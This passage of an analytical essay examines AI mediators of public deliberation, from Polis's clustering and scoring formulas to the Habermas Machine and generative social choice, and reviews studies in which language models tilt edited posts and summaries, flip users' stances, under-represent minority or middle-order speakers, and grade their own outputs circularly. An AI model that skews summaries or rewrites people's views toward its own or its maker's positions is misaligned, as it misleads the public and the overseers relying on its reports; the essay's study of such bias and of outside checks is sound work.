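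Even when all five hold, the skew does not necessarily grow forever. If each round adds one unit of new skew and keeps half of the earlier skew, the total approaches two units. It grows without limit only if each round keeps all of the earlier skew or amplifies it.

### What "favour" can mean

A mediator can favour an outcome without wanting it, just as a loaded die favours sixes, and premise 3 requires only this kind of favouring.

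Dietz and colleagues describe evidence that language models give higher scores to text that resembles what they would have written, even where human assessors see no meaningful difference in quality. A mediator with this bias would favour some drafts for their wording, even if it had no preference about their content.

Favouring can also mean that a model's summaries of other people's comments lean towards the model's own answer to the question put to the public. Researchers can find that answer by asking the model the same question many times and recording its most frequent response. This definition does not depend on what happens inside the model.

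The maker has a separate interest, because some outcomes may cost it less than others. Anthropic acknowledges a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. This incentive could matter even if the model had no information about the company's finances, because training that rewards whatever customers like could produce a model that describes restrictions on chatbots as paternalistic.

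These meanings can conflict. A model trained to be cautious may recommend tighter limits on AI than its maker would find convenient. Almost any slant in the summaries could then seem to confirm premise 3, because a researcher could attribute a lenient summary to the company's interest and a strict one to the model's own position. To avoid this, the researcher has to say which outcome counts as favourable before reading the summaries.

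A fair test could use pairs of comments that differ only in their subject. One comment in a pair might complain that AI tutors give overconfident answers, and the other that human tutors do. If the mediator softens the complaints about AI more than the complaints about people, it treats AI more favourably. Researchers could run this test without deciding whether the mediator has desires.

### When a source vouches for itself

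In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shown four Claude models the full constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. In all 25 of its answers, Claude Mythos Preview said yes in the opening sentence and also raised the problem of circularity. In one answer it asked, "How much can my 'yes' mean?"

We can probably learn something from Mythos Preview's endorsement of the document, but not much. Anthropic's training does not guarantee endorsement, since two of the other models explicitly endorsed the document in only 48% (Sonnet 4.6) and 16% (Haiku 4.5) of their answers. But Mythos Preview's higher rate could mean either that it had better reasons to agree or that its training had worked more thoroughly, and asking the model again won't show which is true.

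Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, studies this difficulty in human knowledge by asking how anybody could show that the senses are reliable. Suppose someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second person can check by looking, but that means trusting the senses again. A photograph doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at it. Alston calls an argument epistemically circular when a person has to rely on a source to accept the evidence that the source is reliable.

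Alston thinks such arguments have some value. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that their senses are reliable, then a long record of correct observations can justify the belief that they are. But the record can't persuade somebody who truly doubts the senses, since that person will doubt every entry in it.

Many philosophers find this too generous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver named Roxanne, who wants to know whether her fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable, without ever having checked the fuel another way. If a model writes a thousand summaries and judges 970 of them faithful, reporting a 97% success rate repeats Roxanne's mistake.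 Alston himself later conceded that believers in crystal balls could defend them in the same way, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that his position has even worse consequences than he thought.

Alston's defence of the senses, even if sound, does little to defend an AI mediator, because he was mainly concerned with what he calls basic sources, which nobody can check without relying on them. People can check a mediator by reading the comments. With the 81,000 replies from Claude users, reading a random 400 would take about 13 hours at two minutes each, and would be enough to estimate how common a view is to within roughly five percentage points. Readers could then detect a large bias in the mediator's numbers, though they might miss a subtle softening in its prose.

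A conflict of interest makes it more urgent to check a model's work independently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once someone has a reason to think a source unreliable, circular arguments from that source can't remove the doubt. When a model grades its own summary of a tariff debate, the problem is that its reliability is untested. When the debate is about AI law, the model may also have a stake in the outcome, so relying on its grade is more like asking a man whether he is honest, a test that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid ridiculed.

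### The founding problem, and checks from outside

Democracies have a similar problem when they begin. A people cannot vote on the rules of its first vote, because somebody must already have decided who may vote, on what, and how large a majority wins. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 set it to take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, although existing law required all thirteen to agree to any change.

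A public deliberation about AI likewise can't use a mediator to discuss which mediator to use until someone has supplied one. In 2023 the organisers chose Polis, wrote the opening request and admitted only people who already followed and discussed AI, all without a vote by participants.

This circularity can't be a fatal objection, or it would also be fatal to parliaments, which routinely write the rules for their own elections. Inquiry is circular in the same way. Alston discusses a view, associated with the philosophers Charles Peirce and John Dewey, that people always hold some beliefs fixed while they examine others, and can examine the fixed ones later. He agrees that nobody can justify everything at once. Scientists, for example, inherit their first instruments and assumptions but still discover that some of them are wrong.

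Parliaments and scientists can correct their mistakes because they don't control everything that happens next. Voters can remove the legislators who wrote an election law, courts can strike the law down, and an experiment can contradict the theory behind it. The objection to circularity returns when legislators draw district boundaries that protect their own seats, because this weakens voters' ability to remove them.

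In 2004, British Columbia had 160 randomly selected citizens, rather than politicians, propose a new electoral system. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote in a 2005 referendum but failed because the legislature had set the threshold at 60%.

A circular process is therefore defective unless it has a check on the result that the mediator does not control. If the mediator's maker has an interest in the outcome, the check must be outside the maker's control too. A second model from the same company would not be enough, nor would a staff review that outsiders cannot inspect.

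Participants can provide such a check. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a project in which GPT-4 drafted statements about how chatbots should personalise their answers and predicted how much each participant would support them. Relying on those predictions alone would be judging circularity, but the researchers also showed generated statements to participants. In a study on abortion policy, 84% said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

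The Habermas Machine, a mediator built by Google DeepMind, works in a similar way. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, one language model writes candidate group statements and a second, trained from the same base model, predicts how each participant would rank them. The participants then rank the leading candidates themselves. The machine controls which candidates they see but not how they vote, so they can reject a bad statement more easily than they can notice that a better one is missing.

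*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes that participants should be able to contest clauses and that people should hold a veto over the final text. It also proposes tracing each clause to its sources, partly by removing a comment and having the system write the clause again to see what changes. The tracing is useful, but unlike the veto, it relies on the system under examination.

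Lazar and Manuali would go further and keep language models far away from formal democratic decisions, because people who disagree deeply need procedures that are fair and transparent in themselves. An outside check can show that a summary is accurate, but it does not make the procedure more transparent. Their objection applies most directly to governments. A company setting rules for its own chatbot is not making a formal democratic decision, although it comes closer to claiming that it is when it says the public wrote the rules.

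Canada partly met the condition by publishing the raw responses, which let journalists at BetaKit make their own count. When they asked the minister's office how the government's models had weighted the themes, a spokesperson referred them to the public summary and the data file. The journalists could therefore check the result but not the method, and only after the summary had come out. Geist's comparison, which used ChatGPT, was less independent than it appeared, because OpenAI also made one of the four models in the government's pipeline.

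## What clustering and drafting tools decide

The argument about AI mediators starts from discretion, because the same comments can support more than one reasonable summary. How much discretion there is, and who exercises it, depends on how the tool works. Polis's software groups people by their votes and never processes the meaning of what they wrote. The Habermas Machine uses language models to draft one statement for a whole group. Generative social choice, a method from researchers at Harvard and Cornell, drafts several statements and offers a mathematical guarantee about whom they represent.

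### How Polis turns votes into groups

Polis has no reply button. *Computing Consensus* quotes a practical reason that Polis co-founder Colin Megill gave in 2016: removing replies "gets you a matrix", a table with a row for every participant and a column for every statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

Most cells in the vote table start empty because few people vote on every statement. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If it did so in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, where people voted on roughly an eighth of the statements, averages filled well over four-fifths of the table. Polis also drops most people who cast fewer than seven votes, a threshold that Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

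The software then draws a map using principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Polis keeps only these two. Suppose people disagree most about how cautious a chatbot should be, less about politics, and least about children's use of AI. The map might show the first two disagreements and leave out the third.

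Polis fills in missing votes with averages, so people who voted on few statements would otherwise crowd into the middle of the map. To correct for this, it multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 34 of 275 statements ends up about 2.8 times as far from the centre as they would without the correction. The developers added the square root because C/Cₚ alone moved people too far in tests.

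K-means clustering then divides the map into a chosen number of groups, k. It places k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis first forms 100 small clusters to save computing time, then combines them into two, three, four or five groups. It chooses among these using the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to other groups. A new number of groups must score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so that the display doesn't keep changing.

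Polis sorts voters into at least two groups, so a public that agreed about nearly everything would still normally appear as two camps. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) covers 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. About three-quarters of those with a recorded number of groups had exactly two.

The number of groups can also depend on the order in which votes arrive, because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. When Gelauff recomputed the number from the final votes alone, the result matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33, and was lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are better, only that they are different. He also could not reconstruct the reported groups, because the published data includes the votes but omits the intermediate steps.

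### How the grouping can pick the winner

The camps matter because Polis uses them to score statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula behind the scores that selected Anthropic's public principles. For each group, Polis estimates the share who agree with a statement as

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 smooth the result, so that a statement with no votes starts at one half and a single vote can't produce 100% agreement.

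Suppose one group holds 80% of the participants and another holds 20%, and both are large enough for the smoothing to be negligible.

| | Agree in the 80% group | Agree in the 20% group | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 |
| Statement B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 |

A is more popular overall, but B has the higher score. The formula doesn't weight groups by size, so the 20% count for as much as the 80%. It is designed this way to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", and even a small group can give a statement a low score if its members are united against it.

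Changing only the grouping, with every vote kept the same, can change which statement wins. If Polis splits the large group into two halves with identical opinions, A scores 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.486 and B scores 0.75³, or about 0.42. A wins because the majority's opinion now counts twice. A also wins if votes on other statements determine the split and each of the two groups is a cross-section of the public, since A then scores 0.84², or about 0.71, and B still scores 0.5625.

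The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Gelauff's recomputed group counts show that the number of groups often depends on a technical choice that few participants will have heard of, though they don't show how often the top statements would change. The statement "AI should be controlled and have limits" missed the 2023 cut-off by 0.005, and moving a few people between groups might have led to its inclusion.

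The multiplication protects a minority only if Polis places its members in a group of their own. Disabled participants who vote like everyone else on most statements, for example, would probably be spread across the groups, so their opposition to one statement would barely affect its score.

Polis also influences which statements collect votes in the first place. It shows them in a weighted random order, with each statement's weight given by

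[a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a and p are the smoothed shares of agreements and passes, S is the number of votes so far, and E measures how well the statement separates people on the map. The last factor gives new statements extra weight. Agreement also raises a statement's weight, but disagreement doesn't. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement with only agreements has 121 times the weight of one with only disagreements, if E is the same. After 30 votes the ratio is 961. An unpopular demand, such as a ban on chatbots answering any medical question, could therefore become rarely shown before most of its supporters had seen it.

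Some conversations have not had this slant. Polis gave all statements equal weight until January 2018, and a bug made it do so again between March 2025 and July 2026.

Organisers also influence the map, because it can only show disagreements about statements that somebody submitted and a moderator allowed. In Gelauff's sample, organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before opening the vote, and about half required approval for every new one. Staff filtered comments in a somewhat similar way in the 2023 experiment. Participants disagreed in 29% of their votes on the organisers' opening statements, compared with 17% of their votes on statements by participants.

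Finally, Polis describes each group using statements on which its members vote differently from everyone else. It uses statements they reject only if it finds none that they distinctively support. A group united mainly by its objections to AI might therefore be represented by a few mild proposals that its members happen to like.

Polis makes all these choices without a language model. In the Bowling Green experiment, however, which *Computing Consensus* analyses, Polis's developers also gave Claude the summaries it had written of the comments and asked it for new statements likely to win consensus. They imagined that participants could vote on these like any other statement. The same formulas would still process the votes, but a model would have written some of the statements.

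### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe experiments with more than 5,700 people in the UK, which the journal *Science* published in October 2024. A round for one question took about 15 minutes:

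1. Each member of a group of about five privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A generative model wrote many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model, which DeepMind had trained to predict people's preferences, estimated how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select statements for the participants to see.
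5. The participants ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked the winner.
6. Each participant wrote a critique of the winner. The machine drafted revised statements, the participants ranked those, and they then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidates in pairs. The designers chose a rule under which near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which is useful because a language model might produce twenty versions of one idea and only one of another.

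The reward model and the generator both started as copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The team trained the reward model on participants' rankings. The generator wrote group statements, participants rated their quality, and the team trained it further on the highly rated ones. The team then repeated this process with new participants.

This is training circularity on a small scale. People's ratings filtered the generator's output, so training could not simply reinforce its existing tendencies. But people could rate only what the generator had written, so if it never wrote a blunt account of a disagreement, their ratings could not train it to write one.

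The same limit applies when the machine is in use. The later Knight First Amendment Institute paper, by several of the same researchers, says the simulated election did more than any other component to produce statements people endorsed. It also says the system had no special mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse, beyond preventing exact repeats. All the drafts might therefore soften the same complaint.

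The generator can add ideas as well as lose them. In one session on compulsory voting, the winning statement suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, although no participant had proposed this. The participants may well have liked the suggestion, but a reader of the final statement would wrongly assume that it came from them.

### How much weight the minority received

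Tessler and colleagues checked whether the group statements favoured the majority. They used another language model to convert each opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They then measured where each text fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree" for the question, and treated the group statement's position as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's.

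For example, if the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, a statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.29 falls at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. Raising the weight to 0.36 moves the statement to 0.28, closer to the middle.

Tessler and colleagues found that minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the statements revised after the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36. The researchers suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

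The critiques seem to have mattered. In a separate experiment, participants preferred machine revisions written with access to their critiques to those written without it. This rules out that people liked the revised statements only because they came later.

The weights are limited evidence. The positions the team measured in people's written opinions explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed. A vague statement can also fall in the middle of the line without conveying anybody's reasons. And because the weights are averages, minorities in some groups may have received much less than their share while those in others received more. On average, though, the machine does not appear to have ignored minorities, and its second drafts leaned towards them.

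Whether they should lean that way is a value judgement, which measurement can't settle. Some people would call 0.36 a correction and others a distortion. The Knight paper points out that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices further.

The participants moved the other way, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement and the minority growing in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements on its side.

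### What generative social choice guarantees

A single statement has to blend everyone's views or leave some out. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Each statement is supposed to represent an equal share of the participants.

They call their guarantee balanced justified representation. Suppose there are n participants and k statements. The guarantee says that there is a way to match every participant with one statement, and every statement with n/k participants (rounded up or down), so that no group has the following complaint:

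- the group has at least n/k members;
- all of them would rate some possible statement at a certain level or higher;
- every one of them has a match that they rate below that level.

With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. Suppose 60 people would say that "Ban AI tutors in primary schools" captures their view "excellently". The guarantee allows at most 19 of them to end up with a statement that they rate lower, because any 20 would have a valid complaint. It covers every possible statement on the topic, so it applies even if nobody has written that one. But it does not protect a group of only 19, however strongly its members feel.

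In the first round, the model looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The 20 people who rate this statement highest are matched with it and leave the pool. The next round does the same with the remaining 80 people, and the rounds continue until everyone has a match.

The proof that this works is by contradiction. Suppose a group of 20 has a valid complaint. All 20 were still in the pool at the start of the round in which the first of them left, so the model could have chosen the statement they wanted, which had at least 20 ratings at the required level. It chose a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least as good. The person who left must therefore have a match at that level or above, which contradicts the complaint.

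The proof assumes that the model correctly predicts every participant's rating of any statement and finds the best statement out of all possible ones. Fish and colleagues say that no real model meets these assumptions, so they tested how close OpenAI's GPT-4o came.

GPT-4o predicted how a person would rate a statement, using their survey answers about abortion policy and their ratings of four other statements. On a scale from 0 to 6, its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two people rated the same statement differently, it put them in the right order 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

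Finding the best statement was harder because GPT-4o struggled to identify people who could agree on a text. The researchers had it score participants on 50 features of their opinions, then formed groups from the scores, partly with k-means. GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group, and the researchers used the model's own predicted ratings to choose which statement to keep. The drafting tool therefore involves some of the same discretion over grouping as Polis.

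The judging was circular because the same predictions also supplied part of the evidence that the drafts were good. Each statement was scored by the lowest rating that anyone in a random group of four was predicted to give it. By that measure, the best of four generated statements beat all four members' own statements 79% of the time.

The team's abortion survey, in which 84 of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, avoided this problem because a fresh sample of US residents did the rating. They also rated a slate that GPT-4o wrote in a single step, and 78 felt that well represented by it. The researchers then looked for groups with a complaint, using each slate's statements as the alternatives to the other's. The largest such group had five members for the team's slate and nine for the single-step one, well short of the 20 needed to breach the guarantee. That is encouraging,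 but it tests each slate against only five alternatives, while the guarantee covers every statement anyone could write.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up to the original work, accept that the guarantee fails when the model's answers are not optimal. They prove a weaker version that allows for errors in predicting ratings, finding popular statements and judging length. As these errors grow, a group must be larger, and its members must prefer the missing statement by a wider margin, for the guarantee to protect them. The procedure can run without anyone knowing how large the errors are, but someone would have to measure them to know how much protection participants have.

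Boehmer and colleagues also show how much a slate depends on the definition of fairness. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a weaker rule allows a slate with one equally long statement for each side, because everyone has a statement they like. A reader of that slate would think opinion was evenly split. Their stricter rule would give nine-tenths of the text to the majority's view. Group-informed consensus in Polis, applied to the same votes, would give the lone dissenter as much weight as the other nine combined if the dissenter formed a group.

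### Discretion in formulas and discretion in wording

These tools involve discretion both in the formula their designers choose and in the words a language model generates.

| Tool | What designers decide through formulas | What a language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Polis | How to fill in missing votes, draw the map, limit the number of groups, score statements and order them for voting | Nothing in the standard version |
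| Habermas Machine | The voting rule and the goal of endorsement | The candidate statements and each person's predicted ranking |
| Generative social choice | The definition of fair representation, the number of statements and the order of the steps | The wording of the slate and each person's predicted ratings |

A formula is easier to examine. Anyone can read the formula for group-informed consensus, try another and see which statements rank higher or lower. It also can't treat complaints about AI differently from complaints about employers, because it doesn't take a statement's subject into account. It can still help one side of a debate about AI, for instance if that side is a small group whose opposition counts as much as the majority's support. But this would result from how people voted, and a small group in a debate about parking would benefit in the same way.

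A language model's choice of words can depend on the subject, and nobody can read the rule behind it. Mathematical guarantees still leave the model free to choose between some wordings. Suppose a group of participants would give the top rating to both "AI should never control humans" and "People should keep meaningful oversight of AI". Generative social choice treats these statements as equally good because its guarantee depends only on ratings, so the model may return either. A developer who trained one chatbot on each statement might get rather different chatbots.

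A model predicts what people would prefer by reading text, but its predictions are numbers, so researchers can compare them with people's real ratings. The Knight paper warns that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Such errors would give those people less influence over the draft, even though the voting rule treats everyone equally.

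The first premise of the argument therefore holds for all three tools. It holds for Polis because of choices its designers made in advance. Those choices can't change in response to a model's stake in the outcome, so the possibility that a mediator might favour AI is a greater concern with the drafting tools.

### The objection that agreement is the wrong goal

Volpe (2025), as summarised by Zaghouani, argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reason together without being steered to a particular end. Volpe adds that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that choices about what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine preferences already reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

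The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, writing in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, objects that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never talked to one another. In Sætra's view, deliberation builds trust and respect partly through direct disagreement. The experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether people came to respect their opponents. The machine might therefore produce wording that everyone accepts while the underlying conflict remains, and Sætra fears that it could become a "consensus machine".

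In one set of experiments, the machine increased the share of groups whose members all took the same side from 23% to 39%. Groups did not converge comparably when participants only read and rated one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues present the machine's effect as a benefit, but these critics consider it part of the problem.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. People may endorse it because it describes their differences fairly, and still disagree afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper develops this answer by explaining that "common ground" can mean things people accept for the sake of a discussion without personally believing them, and that a statement could say the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. The statement would then be a proposal for further debate that people could reject. The paper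 reports that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, but concedes that trust and empathy are largely missing from this kind of exchange. It also warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

The reply shows that the machine can describe a disagreement, but not that it usually will. Its training rewarded statements that people rated highly and ranked above others. An honest account of a dispute might score well, but so might a vague sentence that each side interprets differently.

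Vagueness is a particular problem for rules about AI. A rule like "AI should respect people's autonomy" could win support both from people who want fewer restrictions on chatbots and from people who want AI kept out of personal decisions. The developer would then have to choose which group's interpretation to follow, and could claim public endorsement either way.

The objection has less force against a slate. Fish and colleagues let each statement express a whole viewpoint because they expected the alternative to produce vague, inoffensive text. Their abortion slate included clear statements for and against legal abortion. In the 2023 experiment, a slate might have kept both the statement that put the common good above individual rights and the one that put individual liberty first. Anthropic would still have had to choose between them for training, but readers could have seen that it was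 making a choice.

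## Whether language models tilt summaries toward their own positions

The second premise of the argument is that a mediator's choices favor some sides over others. If they favored no side, its discretion would do little harm. Researchers have found many lopsided summaries, but a model's own view is only one possible cause.

Suppose 100 people comment on whether chatbots should refuse medical questions. Seventy want refusals, thirty don't, and a model's summary mentions only the seventy. The model may have overstated the more common view, which is majority exaggeration. It may have made little use of the thirty comments because they sat in the middle of a long file. Or, if the model recommends refusals when someone asks it directly, its own answer may have pulled the summary that way. An experimenter can tell these errors apart by changing the input:

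| Error | If seventy people oppose refusals instead | If someone shuffles the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Majority exaggeration | The summary now leans against refusals | The lean stays the same |
| Loss of comments by position | The lean still depends on the order | The lean changes |
| Pull toward the model's own view | The summary still leans toward refusals | The lean stays the same |

Only a bias toward the model's own view directly supports the premise, because it shifts summaries in the same direction whatever the public wrote. Exaggerating the majority shifts them toward whichever view is most common, and omitting comments because of where they appear in the input favours people who happened to comment at the right time.

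In the original example, the summary would favour refusals whether the model exaggerated the majority's view or tilted toward its own. An experiment can separate these two explanations only if participants are evenly split or the model sides with the minority.

### Edits of single posts

The most direct evidence comes from editing rather than summarising. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on human-written texts about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. In one task the models turned an argument into a social media post, and in another they improved an existing post. They were instructed to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Eight of the models have open weights, and the ninth is GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model.

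Each model edited one text at a time, so it could not exaggerate a majority view or lose content from a long input. The team also balanced the posts for and against each topic. This design rules out two of the three explanations.

To score opinions, the team represented each text's meaning as numbers, as Tessler and colleagues had done, using five embedding models. For each topic, they averaged the numbers separately for texts that people had labelled as in favour and as against. A new text scored close to 1 if it resembled the average text in favour, and close to 0 if it resembled the average text against. The five models' combined score classified about 87% of the human-written posts correctly. An edit's tilt is the edited text's score minus the original's.

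In one example, a person joked that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made them ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. The post scored 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, turned it into a proud declaration by "a vocal advocate for equality", and that version scored 0.97.

When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it pushed them toward the "in favour" side on feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and toward "against" on atheism. The other models behaved similarly, except for a few combinations of model and topic where the shift was not statistically significant.

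These averages leave out edits that moved a text from one side to the other, because a user would probably reject them. The team counted such flips separately. Here are five topics for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Topic | Gemma: against became in favour | Gemma: in favour became against | Luna: against became in favour | Luna: in favour became against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
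| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

Some flips look like misreadings. One person wrote sarcastically that cracking summer ice was "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model from Mistral returned a sincere warning about Arctic ice. The model may have missed the sarcasm, but if misreadings mostly favor one side, they still misrepresent people on the other.

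### Whether the tilt follows the model's own view

Tsirtsis and colleagues also had the models write a statement of belief on each topic and scored it the same way. Across five models and six topics, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the tilt of its edits was .41. Stated opinion therefore accounts for only about 17% of the variation in tilt (.41 squared). The 30 pairs of model and topic also provide less information than 30 independent results would, because models from different companies had similar opinions and tilts.

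Atheism is a clear exception. The models wrote favourably about it but tended to make posts less favourable to it when editing them. For instance, Gemma turned a post denying that Jesus was real into one about how his story "continues to inspire". Training that discourages offence to believers would explain this edit better than any view about whether God exists.

The results for politicians also don't fit a simple political lean, since Gemma made posts more favourable to both Clinton and Trump. A general habit of agreeing could explain that. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes simulated debates between two language model agents. The agents' opinions usually converged on a point that depended on the topic, often close to the opinion the model gave without an assigned position. But one model, DolphinMixtral, drifted toward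 agreement on some topics even when the researchers negated the statement under debate. A habit of agreeing can't explain the death penalty edits, though, which went strongly the other way.

The scoring method could also be at fault. If it rates upbeat, polished writing as "in favour" regardless of content, nearly any improvement in the writing would look like a tilt. As a check, the team told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views. The scores moved as expected, and the tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to real changes in the text, but they could still contain a constant error. Human raters could check for this, and the team recommends involving people in future work.

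A model's own view is also hard to identify. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found that including arguments for or against a position in a prompt moved models' answers substantially toward the side argued. A mediator processes hundreds of arguments before it writes a summary, so its answer to a bare question may not be the view that affects the summary. If most of the comments argue for one side, this shift would look like exaggeration of the majority view.

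A company's instructions can also cause a tilt. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to give background on users' posts, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's background claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. X's published instructions for Grok included a guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". Without that guideline, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

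A single line in a prompt can therefore tilt a summary in a way that has little to do with the model's usual opinions. This makes ISED's decision not to publish its prompts more serious, because outsiders can test the four models it used but not the instructions it gave them.

Taken together, the editing results make it likely that models pull text toward their own views, but the effect is weak and has exceptions. These results come from editing one post at a time. A model summarizing a thousand comments has many more chances to tilt the result, but also much more text to keep the summary close to what people wrote.

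### Which opinions summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of public opinion. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models write 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymaking.

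The researchers used these ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that scores a summary from one person's point of view. It scored 18 summarising models between 0.55 and 0.62 out of 1, so the choice of model made little difference overall.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were less representative of participants who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

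The researchers then used software to find the responses that least resembled the others, and the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same relative size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

This is good evidence that summaries under-represent unusual opinions, but it does not show that they lean toward the model's own view. The comparison did not use the models' own positions on tariffs, and the minorities did not all belong to one side. For example, one person who felt in the minority wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, and one of the responses the software picked out came from someone who uses AI to help brew kombucha.

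On tariffs, the software selected the most unusual tenth of each group (supporters, opponents and neutral participants). Because this minority included the same proportion of each group, a summary could leave out all of its members without leaning for or against tariffs.

Majority exaggeration fits these results better. So does ordinary compression, because any short summary of 1,000 responses will omit unusual details such as the kombucha. Part of the gap might also come from DeliberationJudge, which would produce a gap by itself if it gave low scores to hesitant or eccentric opinions regardless of the summary. The comparison with random groups can't rule this out, because those groups contain only an average share of such opinions.

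### Speaking order and party in the European Parliament

A speaker's place in the order strongly affected summaries of parliamentary debates, although reordering the opinions made no meaningful difference in DeliberationBank. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used five models to summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total. A separate model extracted everything each summary attributed to a given speaker, and a similarity measure compared the result with the original speech. Three experts checked a sample of 30 speakers and judged 96% of the extractions correct.

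Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best when they wrote the summary in one step. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured speakers near the end and entirely ignored many in the middle. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect of speaking order. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly reduce the problem. Having the model summarise each speech separately, under headings such as position and proposal, and then combine the results did help.

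Repetition may explain the difference from DeliberationBank. When 300 people each answer one question in a few sentences, a comment the model overlooks probably has a near-duplicate elsewhere. A parliamentary speech is longer, and the summary has to credit it to a named person.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared parties, after allowing for speaking order. The summaries covered speeches by members of left-of-centre parties more fully than those by other members, and the difference was clearest in the Claude models' summaries. In Phi-4's summaries it appeared only with the stepwise method, because the one-step summaries left out too many speakers from every party. The summaries omitted more of what the other members had said but did not noticeably distort it.

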